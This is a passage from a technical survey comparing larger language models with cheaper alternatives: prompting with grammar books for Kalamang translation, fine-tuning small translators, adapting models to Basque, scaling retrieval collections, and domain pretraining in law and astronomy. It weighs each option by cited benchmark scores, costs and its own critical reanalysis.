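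Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's parallel examples, which make up less than a fifth of the text, from everything else. They then tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences in each translation direction.

| Material in the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang (chrF++) | Into English (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|---|
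| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Parallel examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five closest examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Gemini translated into English as well with only the parallel examples as with the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the book had a 3.6-point advantage, but this shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers laid out the examples neatly with glosses. The book's explanations led to much better scores than an empty prompt, but they also contain many Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. Once they accounted for this, the explanations added no significant improvement.

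The last row shows the most useful result in practice. Searching for a few relevant examples gave a prompt less than a hundredth as long as the book. With this shorter prompt, translations into Kalamang scored higher than with the book, and translations into English scored only one point lower.

Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Back to School*, seem to disagree. They gave GPT-4-turbo dictionary entries, sentences and whole grammar books for 16 languages, and found that the books helped most in languages with fewer than about 1,000 parallel sentences available. Adding the book raised the model's score from 27.6 to 34.8 when it translated Kalamang into English, but lowered it from 41.9 to 37.3 in the other direction. They didn't separate the books' explanations from their examples, so the extra examples and vocabulary could explain the improvement.

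Information about grammar can help these models on tests of grammar. Gemini did better at spotting scrambled Kalamang sentences when the examples came with a long, standardised list of grammatical features, such as word order. But the same list didn't reliably improve translation.

### A small translator against a large model

Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.3B version of NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, on the book's roughly 1,200 parallel sentences, which took an hour on one graphics card. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as Gemini given the whole book when translating into Kalamang (34.2 against 34.4), but well below it when translating into English (28.6 against 34.4). One likely reason is that both models had to learn Kalamang from the same few sentences, while Gemini's much greater training on English helped only when it had to write English.

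Gemini did better than NLLB when it had better material. With the closest examples from the sentences NLLB had trained on, it scored 38.9 into Kalamang. With the book, the word list and another 400 sentence pairs, it scored 43.7 into Kalamang and 46.1 into English. NLLB, trained on the extra pairs as well but not the word list, scored 38.7 and 36.9. Fine-tuning a small translator takes little compute and gives a respectable result, but it wasn't the best way to translate Kalamang.

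The study also includes Llama 3.1 8B, but no 70B model. Without material, Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.5 when translating into English and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 12.7. With the book's parallel examples, Llama rose to 22.1 and Gemini to 34.7. Google hasn't published Gemini 1.5 Flash's size, so the difference can't be attributed to parameter count. But as with the glosses, two models that start with similarly low scores can gain very different amounts from the same text.

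Fine-tuning reduced that difference. The base version of the 8B model, fine-tuned on the book's sentences and given the glossed examples in its prompt, scored 33.1 translating into English, slightly above Gemini's 32.8 with the same prompt. Translating into Kalamang, it scored 28.8, below Gemini's 33.7.

A dedicated translation model can be hard to beat in the languages it covers. NLLB covers 11 of the languages Hus and Anastasopoulos tested. Across both translation directions for each language, it outscored GPT-4-turbo's best result in 19 of 22 comparisons.

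A larger translation model isn't necessarily better, though. In *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*, Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2025) fine-tuned two sizes of NLLB on two related Indigenous languages of Brazil, Guarani Mbya (about 3,300 sentence pairs) and Nheengatu (about 6,700).

| Fine-tuned translator (chrF) | 600M | 3.3B |
|---|---|---|
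| Guarani Mbya to Portuguese | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| Portuguese to Guarani Mbya | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Nheengatu to Portuguese | 66.9 | 66.6 |
| Portuguese to Nheengatu | 69.1 | 67.1 |

Having more than five times as many parameters made no difference, while the gap between the two languages was about 25 points or more. With so little training text, the larger model may have had nothing more to learn. The training set-up may also have hidden an advantage of the larger model. Both models used the same settings, which amount to about 275 passes through the Guarani Mbya sentences, enough for either model to memorise most of them. The 600M model was also distilled, meaning it was trained to imitate a much larger translator, which probably made it unusually good for its size.

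Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that Guarani Mbya is harder to learn than Nheengatu because its word forms are more complex and its word order is freer. But the test may also explain some of the difference. Many of the Nheengatu translations were nearly perfect, and the test sentences averaged under five words. Some of them may have closely resembled sentences in the training set, which came from the same textbooks and dictionaries.

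A large model can also produce training text for a small one. Pei and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 translate 42,240 Manchu sentences using the dictionary and examples. They then trained a translator of about 300 million parameters on these translations and the 3,520 real pairs. The small translator did extremely badly when trained on the real pairs alone, but with the added translations it matched Llama 3 70B working from the full material. Someone with a large archive in one language could therefore pay for a large model once and then run a small one.

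### The same exam in 29 languages

Translation tests how well a model handles a language, but many users want to ask about medicine, law or engineering in their own language. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) translated 11,829 difficult exam questions from English into 28 other languages and tested 36 models. Most questions have ten possible answers, and the models received five worked examples but no reference material.

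The researchers compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4B to 32B. The score rose by 20.5 points in Wolof, a West African language, and by 12.6 points in English. They conclude that low-resource languages benefit more from scale.

| Qwen3 | 4B | 32B | Gain (points) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.2% | 71.8% | 12.6 | 31% |
| Wolof | 5.6% | 26.1% | 20.5 | 22% |

That conclusion depends on the measure. The score rose by more points in Wolof, but the share of wrong answers fell proportionally more in English. The smallest model's Wolof score was also below the 10% or so expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Several points of the Wolof gain may therefore come from the larger model picking one of the options more often. Even the 32B model got nearly three-quarters of the Wolof questions wrong, and the gap with English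 had shrunk only from 54 points to 46.

Differences between model families can be larger than this. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 40.7% in Zulu, more than twice Qwen3 32B's 17.9%, although Qwen did better in English. DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, with reasoning switched on, were within about a point of each other in English, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.6% in Wolof and the Qwen3 model 36.9%. Anyone choosing a model for a low-resource language needs to test it in that language, since neither the English score nor the parameter count is a reliable guide.

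Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. It doubled Qwen3 32B's score in Zulu, to 35.2%, but lowered it in Yoruba from 25.7% to 18.8%.

### When the subject is local too

The exam questions were translations, so most of the knowledge needed to answer them exists in English. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) included questions originally written in Basque, some about the Basque Country. Basque has far more resources than Manchu or Kalamang, but its share of the web is about a thousandth of English's.

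One study tested the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B before and after adapting them to Basque. The adaptation was further training on 4.3 million Basque documents (about 3.5 billion tokens), mixed with English instructions and answers to keep the models from forgetting how to behave as assistants.

| Test in Basque | 8B | 8B adapted | 70B | 70B adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests | 50.8% | 62.3% | 68.1% | 77.5% |
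| General exam (MMLU) | 50.4% | 57.0% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| World trivia | 67.1% | 74.6% | 83.5% | 87.4% |
| Local trivia | 45.0% | 65.2% | 53.5% | 77.7% |
| Basque proficiency | 34.1% | 52.8% | 43.6% | 68.0% |

On average, the plain 70B model beat the adapted 8B by 6 points. It was ahead by 11 points on the general exam and 9 on world trivia, but behind by 12 on local trivia and 9 on language proficiency. More parameters helped much less with things that people mostly write about in Basque, because the training text contained little about them.

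Adaptation added 9.5 points to the 70B model's average, slightly less than the 11.5 it added to the 8B model's. On the general exam, the 70B model gained almost nothing, while the 8B model gained nearly 7 points. But the 70B model gained more on local trivia (24 points, compared with 20), even though it started higher, and it also gained more in language proficiency. So the larger model learned more of the new knowledge from the same documents, as Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies would suggest. Training it also took almost nine times as much computation as training the 8B model.

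Basque speakers also preferred the larger model. About 1,680 people, who were free to ask their own questions, compared answers from pairs of models and preferred the adapted 70B model to the adapted 8B versions. They rated its Basque about as highly as that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, though GPT-4o's answers had better content. The comparison didn't include the unadapted 70B model, so it can't show what the adaptation added at that size.

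Among the 8B models that started from an assistant version, the adaptation improved scores in Basque but lowered them in English and Spanish. The drop in Spanish could matter to a Basque hospital, where staff also work in that language.

These results help explain why some designs favour larger models much more than others. A larger model has the advantage when it can draw on English for most of the task. On the translated exam, it may already have stored the answer and only need to understand the question. With a gloss, it only has to turn the parts into good English. But a translator fine-tuned on 3,300 sentences of Guarani Mbya has to learn nearly everything about the language from those sentences, and extra parameters can't supply words missing from them.

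Whether a larger model closes the gap in a specialist field may depend on whether the field's texts also exist in a larger language. The closest Basque test is EusExams, which uses questions from exams for public-service jobs. The plain 70B model scored 63% and the adapted 8B model 56%, perhaps because much of the law and medicine in such exams also appears in Spanish text. Results in a field whose texts exist only in the small language, such as a regional medical tradition, would probably be more like those for local trivia, where the 70B model beat an adapted 8B model only after training on the Basque documents, and then by 12 points.

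## When can retrieval replace a larger model?

A developer who wants better answers from an 8B model can replace it with a 70B model or give it documents to search. Both cost money, so it helps to know how large a document collection would improve accuracy as much as the larger model would. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Less LLM, More Documents*.

They divided about 264 million English web pages into 12 units of about 22 million each. Five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6B to 14B, answered general-knowledge questions while searching one unit, then two, and so on up to all 12. Each model always received eight short passages, so a larger collection could give it better passages but not more of them.

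Their measure, n*, is the smallest collection at which a small model matches a larger one that searches a single unit:

n* = smallest n for which score(smaller model, n units) ≥ score(larger model, 1 unit)

Ning and colleagues scored answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. A smaller model has caught up once it does so on either score. These are the F1 scores on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches:

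| Units searched | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 29.9 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 48.9 |
| 12 | 35.6 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 50.4 |

With one unit, the 4B model scores 40.3 and the 8B model 42.4. A second unit takes the 4B model to 44.2, above the 8B model's score, so n* is 2. With a third, it also passes the 14B model's 44.3. The 1.7B model does not get that far, even with all 12 units.

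The 14B model in this comparison can search only one unit. When it can search the same three units as the 4B model, it leads again by 3 points. A bigger collection can therefore make up for a smaller model, but a larger model with the bigger collection still does better.

The other two question sets gave similar results:

| Smaller model catching up | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
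|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B with 1.7B | 6 units | 10 | 9 |
| 1.7B with 4B | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4B with 8B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8B with 14B | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Some of these matches are fragile. On WebQuestions, the 0.6B model caught up on exact match with 9 and 10 units but fell behind again with 11 and 12, and it never caught up on F1. The 1 in the last row means the 8B model was already level with the 14B on exact match.

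### Did mid-sized models really gain most?

Ning and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models gain most from a larger collection. This is partly because their measure compares each model with the next larger one. On Natural Questions with a one-unit collection, the 0.6B model trailed the next size by 8 points and the 4B trailed by only 2, so the 4B had a much smaller gap to close. Measured in points, the gain from expanding the collection to 12 units falls steadily with model size, from 10.2 for the 0.6B model to 6.2 for the 14B.

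Retrieval closed slightly more of the remaining gap to a perfect score for mid-sized models than for the 14B model. The 1.7B model closed the largest share on Natural Questions (15%, against 11% for the 14B), and the 4B model closed the largest share on TriviaQA (34%, against 33%). *SePer* (2025) also found that mid-sized models benefit most from retrieval, and suggests that this is because they know less than large models and absorb the passages better than small ones.

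The researchers attribute the gains to coverage, meaning how often at least one of the eight passages contains the answer. One question asked which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst". With four units, the search found a page that names Sprite. To check whether the models were also reading better, they calculated

utilisation = share of initially missed questions now answered correctly / coverage

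This ratio stayed roughly constant as the collection grew, which supports their view. That was to be expected, since the model, the prompt and the number of passages didn't change. Coverage also explains why the returns diminish. Beyond about five units, adding another rarely made a measurable difference.

The ratio is less useful for comparing model sizes because its numerator includes only questions that the model missed on its own, while coverage appears to include all questions. The questions that a 14B model misses are probably harder, and the web may answer them less often. This could explain why the ratio peaked near 42% for the 1.7B and 4B models and was lower for the 14B, even if the 14B reads no worse. A passage can also contain the answer only by coincidence, and small models sometimes fail to use a passage that does answer the question.

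### A formula for retrieval and training

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how to divide text between training a model and filling a searchable store. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. Then they tested each model with stores of different sizes, the largest holding up to 20 tokens per parameter. Their formula predicts the loss, which is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability:

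loss = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D / 10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

P(N, D) = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + L₀

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of stored tokens, all in billions. P is the loss without retrieval, which falls as the model or its training text grows. The rest of the first line is the gain from retrieval. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each of nine tests. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if ζ is positive, models with less training per parameter gain more. Both were positive on seven of the nine tests.

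In the median case, a retrieval store with one token per model parameter gave 91% of the largest gain observed. For a 1B model, that is a billion tokens, and making the store up to 20 times larger added little.

In models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieval kept 72–92% of its benefit even when the store held text the models had already trained on. So retrieval helps a model use facts it has seen but cannot reliably produce, as well as facts it has never seen.

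The effect of size reverses when gains are measured by accuracy instead of loss. On all six multiple-choice tests with usable results, larger and more thoroughly trained models gained more correct answers from retrieval. In a hypothetical example, retrieved passages raise a small model's probability for the right option from 2% to 8%, but also raise a wrong option from 5% to 12%. The loss improves a lot, but the model still picks the wrong option. A larger model that was already close to picking the right option may need only a small increase in its probability.

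Singh and colleagues tested how far the formula can be extended by leaving out one model size at a time and predicting its results from the others. The average error for the 3B model was only 5.3%, although the largest model used to predict it had 1 billion parameters. Going from 3B to 8B is a similar proportional increase, but a 70B model is 23 times larger than anything they trained. The formula is also untested at the amount of training used for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with at most about 150 for their models.

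Taken at face value, the constants for Natural Questions (δ = 0.60, ζ = 0.26) imply that a 70B model's loss would fall about half as much as an 8B model's if both had trained on the same text. But we can't tell from this which model would gain more correct answers. In the accuracy version of the formula, the gain grows indefinitely with model size, which is impossible because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Natural Questions has no usable accuracy version because the models' exact-match scores hardly changed. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to loss at 8B but of little use at 70B.

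### Where retrieval stops helping

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models in *RAG in the Wild*. Their collection of 1.4 trillion tokens combined ten sources, including Wikipedia, medical abstracts, computer code and general web pages. Each model received the five best passages. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3 on SimpleQA (obscure facts), SciQ (school science), MMLU (a general exam), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and CSBench (computer science).

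| Score (%) | 4B alone | 4B with retrieval | 32B alone | 32B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 6.8 | 33.9 | 10.5 | 34.7 |
| SciQ | 53.0 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.1 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 55.2 |
| MMLU | 66.0 | 68.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| CSBench | 65.3 | 66.1 | 76.0 | 72.2 |

On obscure facts, the 4B model with retrieved passages scored three times as high as the 32B model without them, and about the same as GPT-4o without them (34.3%). On the other tests, the 4B model with retrieval still scored below the 32B model alone. Retrieval closed a quarter of the gap on MMLU and less than a tenth on CSBench.

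Xu and colleagues conclude that, except on factual questions, retrieval mainly helps smaller models because larger ones have already stored the relevant knowledge. That would explain why retrieval didn't help a larger model, but not why it lowered the 32B model's score on SciQ by 4.5 points. Another possible explanation is that larger models use retrieved passages less well.

But as Kawada and Kellis showed, the same evidence can help a weak model and harm a strong one that reads it equally well. A simple calculation can test whether that is enough to explain the loss. Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly on its own. The passages fix a share a of its wrong answers and spoil a share b of its right ones. Then

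change in score = a × (1 − p) − b × p

On SciQ, a = 58% and b = 31% give the right result for both the 4B and the 32B model, so the 32B model's loss can be explained without assuming that it reads worse. The same rates correctly predict the 8B model's gain of 2.1 points. On the other five tests (the ones in the table and another science exam), the same method predicts the 8B model's score to within 2 points. This is weak evidence that larger models gain less because they know more, since the 8B model's starting score is between those of the other two.

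Better passages also removed most of the loss on SciQ. When Xu and colleagues used a second model to choose the best five of 30 passages, the 32B model's score rose from 66.0% to 69.8%, nearly matching its score without retrieval. The extra step made no difference on CSBench.

In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case that the quality of the collection matters. They filtered out low-quality web pages, added textbooks and other educational material, and ran a fast approximate search followed by a more exact one. With retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 39.8% to 53.1%, and they report that the gains persisted in a 70B Llama model. So retrieval can help even a large model on exam questions if the search is good enough.

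### Choosing where to search

A model with several sources available also has to search the right one. For Qwen3 32B, searching only the medical abstracts cut its SimpleQA score from 10.5% to 1.5%. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a one-sentence description of each source and asked them to choose one, or none, for each question. Letting the models choose often gave worse results than searching every source at once, and sometimes worse results than not searching. A 32B model chose no better than a 4B model.

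The paper argues that choosing sources better could help a lot, because some questions were answered correctly only with one particular source. Some of those cases are probably luck, since with ten sources and four options per question, some sources will produce the right letter by chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, computer code was the only source that worked for 1.9% of the questions on the general exam, compared with 1.3% for Wikipedia.

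Searching a broad collection of text instead of a specialised one is often good enough. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024), which introduced the collection that Xu and colleagues used, found that this collection matched specialised ones on medical exam questions. The search drew more heavily on scientific papers for those questions, although it was not set up to favour them.

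Model size matters more in later work. In *OmniRetrieval* (2026), letting the model keep three candidate sources made almost no difference at 2B parameters but clearly helped at 27B, because the smallest model kept proposing the same kind of source. A small model built for searching may solve this problem with less compute. *ADAPT* (2026) tested how well models choose among 14 online services, and a search model with 0.6 billion parameters was right about 70% of the time, compared with 66% for Llama 3.1 8B.

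### When more documents make things worse

In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 500 questions about a fictional company on increasingly large collections of its files. The smallest collection held all the relevant documents and some misleading ones, and each larger collection added only irrelevant files from the same company. The same 27B model answered the questions for every collection.

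| Documents | 1,144 | 21,614 | 511,959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 74.7 | 64.9 | 50.5 |
| Search by meaning | 58.1 | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| Agent browsing the files | 77.4 | 62.6 | 30.7 |

BM25 is a decades-old method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Its performance declined least, but it still lost 24 points. Each new unit in Ning and colleagues' study might contain a missing answer, whereas new documents in the company files could only make retrieval harder.

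The agent used 39 times as many tokens as BM25 even on the smallest collection. It did much better on the largest collection when Wang and colleagues let it search with BM25.

Keyword search has an advantage in this test because the questions contain precise terms from the documents. When the researchers reworded a sample of the questions, BM25 fell 7 to 9 points behind the agent on the two small collections they tried, but it still beat meaning-based search. A clinician's question often uses different words from the guideline, so the reworded questions may be more relevant to a hospital.

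### What each option costs

*RAGO* (2025), a study of how to run retrieval systems efficiently, estimates that an 8B model with retrieval can answer 1.5 times as many questions per chip as a 70B model without it. This gain is far smaller than the ninefold difference in size. With a very large collection, searching takes much of the time, and a 1B model with retrieval was no faster than an 8B. The comparison assumes that the smaller model with retrieval answers about as well as the larger one alone. Scores from *RAG in the Wild* support this assumption for obscure facts but not for most exam questions.

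The model also has to process the retrieved passages. Processing text takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens operations. If the passages add 4,000 tokens, and the question and answer take up 300, an 8B model needs about 69 trillion operations, while a 70B model without passages needs about 42 trillion. With passages of this length, the 8B model needs fewer operations only when the question and answer together exceed about 500 tokens. The operation count exaggerates the burden of processing the passages, because a chip can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to generate the answer one token at a time. The 8B model also needs far less memory. Still, processing long passages offsets a good part of the computation saved by using a smaller model.

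Prices for hosted models offer another comparison, although developers don't publish the models' sizes. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) measured an average cost of $0.0028 per question for a "mini" model with retrieval, five times the $0.00056 for the smaller "nano" version with retrieval. Supplying seven passages instead of three raised the average cost by only about half, from $0.0013 to $0.0020. In 2026, *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens, 3.75 times the $0.20 for GPT-5.4 nano.

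Searching a web-scale collection takes a lot of memory. The collection that Lyu and colleagues built needs 456 gigabytes, about three times as much as the parameters of a 70B model, though ordinary server memory is much cheaper than memory on a graphics card. Specialist collections are usually far smaller. At about 1,200 tokens per document, a library of 10,000 documents has 12 million tokens, and its search index would take up only a few megabytes at the compression that Singh and colleagues used.

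### Fields with few documents

Those 12 million tokens are also less than 0.002 tokens per parameter for an 8B model, but the library could still be useful. Singh and colleagues filled their stores with random web text, most of which is irrelevant to any given question. A guideline library can hold far more relevant text per page, and the Kalamang translation tests showed that a small amount of well-chosen text can help a lot.

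Low-resource domains lack the option to keep adding documents. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, a small model could catch up because another 22 million pages were always available. If a field has only one guideline on a disease and it doesn't cover the patient's situation, searching won't find the answer. Ning and colleagues warn against applying their results to specialised collections that models hardly saw in training. They recommend choosing documents carefully and improving the search instead of adding pages of little value.

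The kind of document matters too. When Lyu and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B retrieve from a single source, educational text raised its score on the part of MMLU that includes medicine from 68.9% to 75.2%, while medical research papers raised it only to 70.1%. For a small field, digitising a textbook may therefore help more than collecting every paper, at least for exam-style questions.

In other ways, a small collection makes retrieval easier. The search has fewer similar documents to return by mistake, so simple methods may be enough. *The Other Half of Workflow Portability* (2026) had models extract technical details about supercomputing sites from their documentation. Retrieval with BM25 gave better results than putting the whole collection into the prompt, which used more than twice as many tokens. Accuracy varied only from 84% to 88% across models, partly because a program checked the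 extracted details.

Retrieval is also more likely to make up for a difference in model size when neither model has stored much about the field. SimpleQA is the closest example. Both Qwen3 models had stored very little of the knowledge it tests, and their scores were within a point of each other when they were given passages. Questions about a rare disease or an obscure local rule could show the same pattern if one passage states the answer.

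## When does training on domain data beat a larger model?

A guideline library used by a search program can also serve as training text. Continued pretraining on it mainly makes the field's facts more common in the training data. A fact that appears once in billions of tokens of general text may appear in every tenth document of the library, so storing it becomes one of the best ways to reduce prediction error.

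A small specialist model can beat a large general one because even an 8B model has room for far more than one field. Malaquias Junior and colleagues note that Code Llama 7B, which Meta trained on 500 billion tokens of code, matched the general-purpose Llama 2 70B on programming tests. However, few fields have close to that much text.

Fine-tuning, usually on questions with good answers, teaches the expected form of an answer as well as the content, and a test score can rise for either reason. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. A cheaper method, LoRA, keeps the original parameters and trains a small correction to the model's matrices, the grids in which it stores them:

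new matrix = original matrix + B × A

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million parameters. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the correction has 131,072 parameters, less than 1% as many.

Training on one field can also overwrite knowledge of others, which may be why the programming version of Qwen 2.5 7B covered neighbouring fields so poorly. Developers try to limit this by mixing general text into the domain text, a technique called replay.

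### Specialised training from 1.5B to 14B

Malaquias Junior and colleagues expected larger models to benefit less from specialisation because they have room for both general and specialist knowledge. To test this, they collected 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages. GPT-4o rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for legal content, and a small model trained on those ratings scored the rest. The pages scoring above 3 came to 8.4 billion tokens. Medicine and accounting had much less text, so the researchers lowered the thresholds to 1.4 for medicine and 1.0 for accounting to get the same amount. Many of those pages probably have little to do with either field.

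They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5 at each of four sizes: 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters. The general version was trained on the whole collection once, and the specialised version on one field's pages seven times, which takes the same amount of computation. Both versions therefore had the same amount of extra training in Portuguese, a control most studies of specialist models lack.

The tests were recent Brazilian professional exams, including 478 questions from the bar exam. For each question, the researchers calculated

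perplexity = 1 / P(correct letter)

A model that gives the right letter a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1.

The specialised version did better than the general one at every size and in all three fields. The gap seemed to grow with size in medicine and accounting but showed no clear trend in law. The general version did better on Portuguese exams in other subjects, so the filter hadn't simply selected better-written pages.

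The saving in computation did grow with model size. At 1.5B parameters, the general version took 1.6 times as many tokens to reach its best legal score as the specialised version took to reach its own. At 14B, it took 4.3 times as many.

All of that growth comes from the specialised models. The 1.5B specialist reached its best legal score after 33.6 billion tokens, or four passes through the legal pages, and the 14B specialist after 12.6 billion, or one and a half passes. Multiplying these token counts by the ratios gives about 54 billion tokens for the general version at both sizes, close to the end of training. The larger model learned faster, and because it needed so little training to reach its best score, it had forgotten less of its earlier knowledge by then.

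Each trend rests on only four models. Perplexity also penalises confident mistakes heavily: if a model gives the right answer a probability of 1%, that answer has a perplexity of 100. The larger models' early peak may therefore partly reflect growing overconfidence.

### How much repetition is too much?

In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar early peak for individual facts. They trained seven models of 137 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on 58 billion tokens of educational web pages. Before training, they removed passages that contained any of 28,108 facts from Wikidata, a public database. They then put each fact back as a simple sentence, such as one stating a country's capital, and repeated it between 10 and 10,000 times. They tested the models with four-option questions.

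The models remembered more facts as repetition increased, but only up to a point. With too much repetition, they did worse than models that had never seen the facts. The researchers call this memory collapse and describe it with the formula

share remembered = a × F^b × e^(−cF)

F is the number of repetitions, and a, b and c are constants fitted for each model. F^b represents the benefit of seeing a fact more often. The last term represents the damage, which is negligible at first but eventually outweighs the benefit. The slope of the curve is proportional to b − cF, so the best number of repetitions is b/c.

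At the same number of repetitions, larger models remembered more facts, but they peaked after fewer repetitions. With 75 or 100 billion tokens of general text, the peak came after more repetitions, probably because the facts were spread more thinly and the models had more time to forget them.

The experiment is mainly a warning about repeating identical sentences. At roughly ten tokens per sentence, 10,000 repetitions would make up about 5% of the training text, in only six sentence patterns. A real guideline library is much more varied, but a developer who trains on a small one for dozens of passes could run into the same problem, and both studies suggest that a larger model needs fewer passes. Neither study tested a model near 70B, so a developer would have to find the stopping point by testing the model during training.

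### Astronomy at 8B and 70B

Astronomy offers a comparison at the two sizes of most interest. In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) describe building the specialist model AstroSage-70B from Llama 3.1 70B. They continued its pretraining on about 250,000 research papers, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and a collection of textbooks, with general web text mixed in. Two and a half passes over this data took about 168,000 GPU-hours. After fine-tuning the model, they averaged its parameters with those of three general Llama assistants.

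AstroSage-70B scored 86.2% on AstroMLab-1, a test of 4,425 multiple-choice questions based on review articles that the developers had kept out of the training text. In May 2025 this was the highest score of any model they tested, ahead of OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Professional astronomers score around 67%.

*Achieving GPT-4o level performance in astronomy* reports that the 8B version scored 80.9%. The models' scores without domain training have to be inferred. De Haan and colleagues estimate that this training improved each of their models by about 7 points on this test, twice the 3.5 points typically gained by paying ten times as much for a model in the same family.

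| Llama 3.1 | General | Trained on astronomy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | About 74% | 80.9% | About 7 |
| 70B | About 79% | 86.2% | About 7 |

The closest published score for a 70B model without additional training on astronomy is 80.6%. *AstroMLab 1*, the paper that introduced the test, reports this score for the slightly older Llama 3 70B.

Training on domain data therefore raised scores by about 7 points at either size, and the larger model scored about 5 points higher with or without that training. The trained 8B model roughly matched the untrained 70B, while the trained 70B beat both. Size may not explain all of the 5-point gap between the trained models, because the 70B also had cleaner data and better training settings.

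Earlier attempts at astronomy models had mixed results. *Taramandal-GPT* (2026), a Hindi-language paper that summarises them, reports that astronomy training made Llama 2 7B 7–8% worse, did not improve Llama 3 8B and clearly improved Llama 2 70B. The later success of AstroSage-8B suggests that the smaller models did poorly more because of the training method than because of their size.

AstroMLab-1 mostly tests recall, and letting models reason before answering made little difference to most scores. Harder questions produce larger differences between models. OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 do about equally well on AstroMLab-1, but on theory exams from the international astronomy olympiad they scored 77.5%, 64.7% and 60.6% respectively, according to *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (2025).

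The specialists also lose their lead when they have to write their own answers. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) compares them with newer general models on 204 text-only questions:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| AstroSage 8B | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% |
| AstroSage 70B | 33% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 33% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% |
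| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% |

Here the trained 8B model scored less than half as high as the untrained 70B, although the two had been about level on multiple-choice questions. Training still seems to have helped the 70B model, but its 7-point lead over plain Llama is only 15 questions and could be partly luck. GPT-OSS 20B, a newer general model, did just as well as AstroSage-70B with less than a third of the parameters, so progress in general training had more than made up for the specialist model's advantage.

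Retrieval can also remove a specialist model's advantage. In *AstroRAG* (2026), AstroSage-8B scored 42% on another set of astronomy questions without retrieval, while the general Mistral 7B scored 22%. With retrieval, Mistral scored 79% and AstroSage 77%. The gap without retrieval probably exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because Mistral's F1 score was only 9%, roughly what a model would get by choosing the same letter for every four-option question.

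### Small models that beat much larger ones

*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) compares a model of 124 million parameters with Llama 3 70B, which is more than 500 times larger. The comparison uses a grammar test that checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. One type of pair involves words like "herself". For example, "It's herself that Maria blamed" is acceptable, but "It's herself that blamed Maria" is not.

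They trained the small model from scratch on 100 million tokens of web text, and it scored 37.2% on this construction. Then they replaced 1% of the text with passages that included about 3,000 examples of the construction. The score rose to 78.9%, compared with 49.6% for Llama 3 70B and 55% for Llama 3 8B. With only 30 examples, the small model still scored 72.3%. When a pattern is rare enough, adding a few good examples can evidently improve performance on it more than adding many parameters.

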